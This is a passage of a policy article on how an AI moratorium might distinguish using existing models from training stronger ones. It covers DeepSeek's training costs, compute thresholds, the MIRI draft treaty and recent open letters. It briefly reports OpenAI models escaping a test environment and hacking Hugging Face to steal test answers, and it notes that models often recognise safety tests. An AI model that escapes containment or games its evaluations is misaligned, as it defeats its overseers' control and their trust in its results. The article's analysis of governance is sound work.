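# How a moratorium could separate the use of existing AI from the building of more capable AI

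## What a moratorium would stop and what would carry on

A moratorium on artificial intelligence is a rule that stops a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until some condition is met. Most proposals since 2023 aim at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most also come with an assurance that people may keep the AI they already have. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gave the usual version of this assurance in a 2026 episode, saying that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone else could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before.

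This is technically correct, but it is harder to turn into an enforceable rule, because much of the work of building a new model consists of running an existing one. The life of a single model shows where building and running overlap.

### One model, stage by stage

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model is now well behind the frontier, but DeepSeek published what each stage of the work cost, which few developers of comparable models do. Like any language model, V3 is a very large mathematical function. Its 671 billion weights are the numbers inside that function, and they determine what the model does. Only 37 billion of them are used for any one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. A new model starts with random weights and produces gibberish.

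Pretraining teaches the model to produce language instead of gibberish. The developer feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. DeepSeek did this over 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips a little under two months, or 2.664 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that would cost $5.3 million.

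A rule of thumb converts this into arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token (two to make the prediction, four to work out the correction), so V3 needed roughly

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The more detailed formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10²⁴ for the same model. A training compute threshold is a limit on this number.

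Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given rather than answering it. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours extending the length of text V3 could take in to 128,000 tokens, about a novel's worth. Next came post-training, which means all later training of a pretrained model. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, 0.2% of the total, and produced a usable chatbot.

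Reinforcement learning can do much more than that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built its next model, R1, from the same base model. The company first trained an experimental version without any worked examples. At each step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed rules checked the final answers, and DeepSeek adjusted the weights towards the attempts that scored above the average for their question and away from those that scored below it. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. During the run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of what pretraining had taken. DeepSeek used another 46,000 to produce example data and train the finished R1, which is more readable because the experimental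 version sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

| Stage | What comes out | Chip-hours | Cost | Stronger model afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A base model that continues text | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million | Yes, from nothing |
| Context extension | The same model, able to take in long documents | 119,000 | $0.24 million | Yes, on long texts |
| Post-training of V3 | A chatbot | 5,000 | $0.01 million | Somewhat; mostly easier to use |
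| Post-training of R1 | A reasoning model | 147,000 | $0.29 million | Yes, greatly in mathematics |
| Inference | Text, code, actions | Depends on use | Depends on use | No |

R1 cost about a twentieth as much to train as V3, but only because V3's pretraining had already been done. DeepSeek concluded that the pretrained model already had the potential for complex reasoning and that reinforcement learning unlocked it. Someone defending R1 under a moratorium could therefore call it an old model put to better use. The contest scores make that hard to argue, because R1 was, for practical purposes, a much stronger model than V3.

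The prices also leave out research. DeepSeek's figures for V3 exclude all earlier experiments on architecture, methods and data, and such experiments are a large expense. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI progress, reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces the released model accounts for less than half of what developers spend on research computing. A moratorium that covered only final runs would leave most research computing untouched.

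Since R1, the balance has moved further towards post-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of ever-larger pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a shift since then to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though probably more in total when experiments are included. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project, the main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the other training listed with it. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), however, pretraining still took most of the chip-hours. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team had to run each stage several times to find settings that worked.

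A new model may not come from a single training run. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. An inspector trying to identify when the new model was created would have several training runs to choose from.

### What goes on if all training stops

Inference, which is running a trained model to get output, doesn't change the model's weights. It takes about two operations per active weight per token. For V3 that is 74 billion operations per token, so a thousand-token answer takes around 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. Pretraining V3 took as much computation as about 44 billion such answers.

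A model's weights are stored in a file, which does not wear out, and copying the file copies the model. If all training stopped tonight, existing models would answer as well tomorrow as they do today, provided somebody kept the chips running. But they would have no built-in knowledge of later events, and correcting a fault in their behaviour usually requires more training.

How secure that continued use is depends on who holds the model's weights. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1 online, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains that R1's licence lets anyone use the model freely and build on it. No government could recall those copies. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that users send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, so their access can end overnight. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than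 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 so that the company could comply with US export controls. Nobody had ordered a stop to training, which shows that a state can halt use without halting development, just as it can do the reverse.

Inference is harder to classify as safe than it has looked so far, for two reasons. The first is that agents run on it. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. The model's weights stay fixed, but the task may be AI research. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI estimates that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

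Reinforcement learning also combines inference with training, because the model has to write millions of attempts, and writing them is inference. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that in its compute-heavy stage, producing attempts took 81% of the time of a typical training step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. For most of that stage, the chips were doing the same kind of work they do when they serve a customer. A rule that simply permitted inference and forbade training would be hard to apply to that work.

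### How the wording of proposals has changed

The first proposal to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 22, 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, stated explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It proposed that society enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems it already had while researchers worked on making them safer and more accurate.

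Readers immediately asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute answered nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said most researchers agreed that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify. It also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4" and said systems already on the market would be unaffected.

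These are three different measures (power, computation and size), but in early 2023 the difference hardly mattered because all three had been rising together. The difference matters for R1, which has the same number of weights as V3 and took about 5% more computation, but is far better at mathematics. The letter's advice to make existing systems more accurate has a similar problem. DeepSeek did this, and the result was a more powerful system, which the signatories had wanted to stop.

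Later texts had different targets. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition on one kind of system, superintelligence, until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In July 2026, employees of the AI companies wrote their own letter.

OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan reported that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on July 28, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early version of the published list had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few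 days later. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the frontier as a whole. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

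The employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", in a podcast interview quoted in Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose own draft international agreement would cap training compute, thought the letter still understated the danger. The signatories also disagree with each other. In the comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), one OpenAI employee thinks an indefinite ban may become necessary, and another opposes stopping at all.

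For anyone drawing a boundary, the larger change since 2023 is in the target. The earlier letter was about training runs, which are big, expensive and fairly easy to identify. The employees worry about automated research, much of which is done by agents running on existing models.

### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause is meant to end on a set date or when some modest condition is met, while a ban has no planned end, or one too distant to schedule. The "Halt" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is closer to a ban. It is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades of research. The Halt covers deployment as well as development, so it does not fully offer the usual assurance that existing models would stay in use.

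*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a pause is the slowest pace. The paper's first option is a pause that would require companies to use all their computing for inference for outside customers. A milder version might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research done in the open, leaving 5% for building more capable models. The inference must be for outside customers because a company could otherwise meet the quota by generating attempts for its own reinforcement learning.

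Rodriguez distinguishes two forms of pacing. With checkpoints, companies build at full speed until a model shows a dangerous capability, then stop until they can prove they have it under control. A speed limit applies from the start, for instance through a slowly rising cap on training compute. Checkpoints delay development less if all goes well, but they depend on safety tests, which current models can often identify as tests.

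Companies have already paused training on their own, but it is hard to tell what they stopped. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, but that both were also said to be working on new and more powerful models. Both could be true if the companies paused some training runs and continued the rest of their research, but an outsider can't tell from the word "pause" alone.

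A law would need to be more exact than that, whether it stops development or only slows it. Some cases are clear. A student asking a chatbot to explain a theorem is using a model, and a company pretraining a larger successor is building one. Other cases are harder to classify. A hospital may fine-tune an open model on its own records. A laboratory may take a three-year-old base model and give it the kind of further training that turned V3's base model into R1, or run a thousand agents overnight to propose experiments for the next model without changing any weights. The law would have to specify which of these acts count as use and which count as building.

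## What the boundary has to achieve

A law can draw the boundary badly by forbidding too much, forbidding too little, or leaving people unsure what it forbids. Any of these mistakes can undo a moratorium, and fixing one tends to cause another.

### Too wide, too narrow or too vague

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to set the boundary at data centres. Their bill would ban building additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Fist and Khan object in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that such a ban would slow AI research but also keep the rest of the economy from benefiting from new chips. The same chips can train a model or run one. A company short of chips could keep training by shifting chips away from serving customers, so the bill might restrict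 use more than development.

A ban on all training would also be broad, stopping new models of protein structures as well as new chatbots. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a temporary ban in its scenario AI 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world would pause all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips are used only for inference. The appeal is presumably that governments that distrust each other can check a rule more easily if it has no exceptions.

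It would also stop much safety research, because researchers often have to train models to learn how a fault arises and whether a correction works. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues for restraint mainly because safety research takes time. He admits that leaving room for that research makes an international agreement harder to design. Without that research, though, a pause would waste much of the time it gained.

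Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, also worries that badly calibrated restraint could cause a backlash without improving safety. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about this. She considers the stakes of over-regulation tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and notes that clumsy rules usually slow AI down anyway. She may be right about the stakes, but a rule slows AI down only while it is in force, and hospitals and small firms that lost tools they relied on would probably campaign to repeal it.

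If the boundary is too narrow, companies can keep building more capable AI with methods it doesn't cover. A ban on pretraining alone would have let DeepSeek turn V3's base model into R1. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that innovations making much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to the agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, therefore proposes restricting research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, as well as large training runs. It would still allow training with small budgets or for narrow, safe purposes.

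Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to build a model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. He would permit inference on existing systems because he judges that they are not dangerous by this definition. If agents already do as much of OpenAI's research as Rodriguez reports, that judgment could go either way, depending almost entirely on what "substantially" means.

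A word like that is good enough for a paper on strategy, but a company cannot plan a training run around it, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach. A cautious company would also read it broadly and hold back, letting a bolder rival that read it narrowly get ahead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out five criteria for intervention, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. Two others are that it should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Newcomers have a further reason to dislike unclear rules. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* discusses the investor David Sacks's argument that OpenAI or Google can afford the lawyers and auditors that regulation requires,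 while a new company cannot.

### What a stop would cost

Supporters of a moratorium often argue that stopping development would sacrifice less than it seems, because people have barely begun to use the models they have. Decent evidence supports this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but the share using agents was in single digits for almost every business function. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025.

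Individual users leave a lot unused too. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that, among people who pay for the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile had the model do seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Among active users of the business version, 14% had never used the reasoning feature. OpenAI makes money when people use its products more, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the company Savvi AI, said that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. She added that AI companies would earn more by selling what they have than by spending billions on training.

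But better management won't put all of this unused capability to use. The National also cites a randomised study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar code when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The National attributes this to the way companies organise work, but it is at least as plausible that the tools weren't good enough and the programmers needed better models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar problem in fields where mistakes are dangerous and use lags decades behind invention. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

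The reply is that many of the benefits depend on better models. El Espectador points out that harm done by an AI makes headlines, while nobody counts a medicine discovered three years late as a casualty of regulation. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, on the assumption that AI will eventually drive nearly all economic growth. The figures so far don't show how much of the benefit comes from better models and how much from wider use. Stanford HAI estimates that the value US consumers get from generative AI rose from $112 billion to $172 billion a year between early 2025 and early 2026, but the models improved and their use spread over the same period.

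Organisations adopt AI slowly, so the losses from a stop would probably be small in the first year or two and grow as users caught up with the models they had. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that a stop would stay short. Wolajacy argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would bring an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest after which development would be hard to restart. Grace finds this implausible because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

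The argument from unused benefits also depends on where the line is drawn. Firms can catch up only if they are allowed to connect existing models to their own data and adapt them to their work, and can get enough chips to run them. Semafor expects current capabilities to support years of growth even if frontier development stopped, but says that growth would require more data centres. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would prevent their construction.

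### Regulating uses instead

Governments could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating how people use AI and leaving its development unrestricted. In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a view that favours this approach. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think organisations and institutions will determine how quickly it changes society. For instance, even if an AI finds a drug in a week, the drug will still need years of clinical trials.

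They also expect highly capable models to become widely available. They would therefore put more work into monitoring and controlling AI systems, into defences such as better security for critical infrastructure, and above all into resilience, which limits the damage when defences fail. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but reject it as the main way of keeping society safe. *AGI is not a milestone* gives a reason to distrust capability limits in particular, arguing that no level of capability has special significance because an AI system's effects depend so much on the setting in which people use it.

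Existing law already covers many harmful uses of AI, including fraud and hacking. It deals less well with harm that occurs before a company releases a model. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased prototype, which a rule about customer use would not have covered. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) adds that others could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them to cause harm, even if the company never built a dangerous model.

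Uses can also be harder to police than training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model had spread, a government would have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run it, whereas preventing its training would have required watching only the large clusters.

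Resilience works better in some fields than in others. Fist and Khan point out that software companies can use a new model to find and fix security flaws before attackers get access to the model. They are less hopeful about biology, where AI can already help design working viral genomes and better protective equipment might not arrive in time. They recommend strengthening resilience and preparing to limit the riskiest automated research.

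Kapoor and his colleagues could reply that control inside AI companies is already part of their programme and needs no moratorium. That is enough only if control can keep up with the models. The three doubt that automated research will soon advance rapidly. In their group's first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Fist and Khan cite a METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, though they say AI's present effect on the speed of progress is unclear.

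### The Brookings objections, three years on

Soon after the 2023 open letter, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that a US moratorium would be close to unenforceable. The government would not raid companies and lacked the staff and technology to verify compliance, so it would have to ask companies and universities to certify that they were obeying, with no easy way to list who had to certify. Without a whistleblower, breaches would be nearly impossible to detect. Unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few uses, data and computing power are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses.

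This no longer applies well to the largest training runs. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes, and a handful of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. A regulator could start its list with the owners of those data centres.

For smaller runs the objection is stronger, and it may get stronger still. The estimates that Barnett collects for algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given capability. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. Two years later, the same training would take

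10,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 1,100 chips at the slow rate, or 10,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 3 chips at the fast one.

An inspector could still hope to find 1,100 chips, but not three. Restrictions on research could slow the fall, but Carlsmith considers algorithmic research much harder to monitor than chips. Barnett hopes governments could keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, but concedes this would be far less effective if AI systems did the research.

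Brookings also asked how a law would measure the size of an AI system, who would measure it, and whether the ban would cover techniques for building powerful AI with less training. These questions are all still open, and R1 has made the last more urgent. Brookings also found no US agency with clear authority to order a moratorium. That objection still stands, and the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill introduced in July 2026, had not become law by early December.

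The strength of the objection about other countries depends on how long the moratorium lasts. Brookings warned that a US moratorium would not bind other countries and would put the US at a disadvantage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. Slower US progress would therefore give them less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and argues that it has room to slow down.

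These estimates support a short slowdown by the US alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. He quotes Amodei, who supports pacing but calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The Free Beacon doubts that a treaty would help, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That record could also count as a fair success, given that the treaty is more than half a century old.

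### Six cases

The following cases are hard to sort by a single test because a rule that handles one sensibly may mishandle another.

| Case | What happens | Computing | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A hospital uses an existing chatbot to draft 500 patient letters a day | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year | No model |
| B | A laboratory trains a protein model from scratch | 10²⁴ FLOP | A new narrow system |
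| C | A start-up fine-tunes a downloadable model on legal contracts | 10²² FLOP | A copy of a general-purpose model |
| D | A company runs very large reinforcement learning on a three-year-old pretrained model | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | An old general-purpose model |
| E | A company has 1,000 agents, running on a model it already sells, design experiments for the successor | 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a night, plus the experiments | Test models, and later the successor |
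| F | A customer runs 50 agents on bought access to that model for its own AI research | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a night, plus any experiments | Whatever the customer trains |

The inference figures assume a model the size of V3, letters of a thousand tokens, and a million tokens per agent per night. The hospital in case A would have to draft letters for about 700 years to use as much computing as the start-up's single training run. All six cases are hypothetical, but the hospital closely resembles a real case in the Netherlands. OpenAI describes a general practitioner, Fleurique Franke, who uses ChatGPT to draft replies for her two clinics' 4,300 or so patients and checks each one herself. She estimates that this saves her a third of her time.

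The protein model might have 100 billion weights and learn from 1.7 trillion tokens, each standing for an amino acid, a building block of proteins. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, training it would take 2,048 chips about 16 days and cost around $1.6 million. It would use a hundred times as much computing as the start-up, even though it would be unable to write text.

The start-up serves law firms and has no interest in building frontier AI. It could train its copy on about 45 billion tokens for roughly $16,000. But a different start-up could spend the same amount training the same model to write better AI research code, and the two runs would look much alike to an outside observer.

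In case D, the company can truthfully say that pretraining finished before the moratorium began. It then uses about nine times as much compute for reinforcement learning as V3's pretraining took.

A year of nightly work by the agents in case E uses about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, under 3% of what the protein model uses. The model they run on is already on sale, but their purpose is to help build a more capable one. The customer in case F may be giving its agents the same instructions. That customer could be a rival AI company, a university group or a team studying safety. The developer sees only the requests it receives.

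## Setting a limit on training compute

The simplest way to separate building AI from using it is to measure the computation used in training. A training compute threshold bans, or requires permission for, any training run that uses more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Running a finished model doesn't count toward the threshold. Regulators like this measure because developers have to know it, at least roughly, before a run starts. A company can't reserve chips until it has decided how large the model will be and how much text to train it on.

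### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb that gave about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 can be written as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into the prediction, because the chips multiply each weight by an input and add the result to a running sum. The correction takes four because the chips have to calculate how the error depends on the weight and also how it depends on the signal passing through it, and each calculation takes another multiplication and addition.

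An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can calculate the maximum possible compute from the chips instead. DeepSeek used H800 chips for 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the run can't have used more than 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at that precision. But DeepSeek did most of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle about twice as fast, so the maximum is 1.9 × 10²⁵. The true figure is far lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. An inspector could be sure from the chip records alone that V3 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that it took less than 10²⁵.

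MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measures training compute as the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a company can't reduce its total by changing the number format. It also defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

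However, the draft applies its limits to each run, and its definitions don't mention adding successive runs together. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A moratorium would need a similar clause to stop companies from exceeding the limit by splitting training into several runs.

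### The MIRI draft

MIRI published the draft in November 2025. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades, while people keep the AI applications they have now. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, the parties would also give up activities that bring it materially closer. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto over its decisions.

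The table shows the limits, with the cost of the chips at the speed and rental price DeepSeek reported for V3.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to $16,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval beforehand and monitoring | $16,000 to $1.6 million |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Over $1.6 million |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | Over $160,000 |

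A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if they saw worrying abilities.

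Under the draft, the coalition also assumes that anyone who develops AI beyond these limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. This is useful because nobody has to prove what the developer intended, or argue about whether a model would "substantially" help to build a dangerous one.

MIRI's team would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit training compute instead because it can be estimated before training, when nobody can yet confidently predict a new model's abilities. They describe the limits they propose as best guesses and give a different reason for each.

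The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than was used to train several strong open models of 2025. Besides V3, it mentions DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). MIRI expected models below the limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted some room for those methods to improve.

The lower limit, 10²² FLOP, is about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a week at full speed, or in three weeks at the speed DeepSeek achieved. Together, those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. A hobbyist wouldn't use that much compute by accident, and models trained at this scale have so far seemed harmless. The coalition could also test models trained between the lower and upper limits to see whether methods were improving despite the ban.

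The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running copies of the published models, but MIRI thinks they could prevent large modifications.

MIRI cites arms control as a precedent. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. There is also precedent for a cap below the current maximum, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits that required the signatories to scrap dozens of large warships they already had. Numerical limits also leave less room for argument than verbal ones. But the analogy is imperfect because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measures only the computation that goes into a model, and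 developers get more out of the same amount every year.

### Thresholds already in law

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law. Those for general-purpose models are all higher than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
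| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report the training, security measures and safety test results to the federal government |

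None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. In the EU, passing 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if it looks dangerous enough. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

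A compute threshold that is accurate enough for a reporting duty may not be accurate enough for a ban. A company that crosses a reporting threshold with a harmless model has to write some reports, but under a moratorium it would lose the model.

There is now good evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is too high even for reporting. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than that.

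The company seems to have expected more of its models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. In early 2025, it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below that threshold.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that some of its models under 10²⁶ FLOPs had advanced the frontier. His remarks were reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Regulators who relied only on a threshold at that level could therefore miss capable models. He said regulation had not covered the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known case so far of models escaping their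 developer's control, because it relied on compute in this way. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had already reported that the break-in fell outside SB 53, a law written for the most dangerous models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed after vetoing a broader bill.

Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objects to a cutoff at that level, again because of the burden on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argues the cutoff is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models.

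That comparison looks weak after Kaplan's disclosure, since a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. Other companies may use more. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their figures. A smaller developer would pay about $16 million in chip time for 10²⁵ FLOP at DeepSeek's rates, before salaries and experiments. A company that can afford this can probably afford to write a safety report, but it might not survive a ban on its only product.

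### How better methods wear a limit down

Anthropic could stay under 10²⁶ operations because its methods improved. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and this kind of progress gradually makes any fixed limit on compute ineffective.

Suppose that a certain capability takes C₀ operations today and that the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes

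C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ,

so the time until it fits under a limit L is

t = ln(C₀ ÷ L) ÷ ln(r).

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would come within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after ln(100) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years.

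| Years from now | FLOP needed for what takes 10²⁶ today | What 10²⁴ FLOP would buy, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
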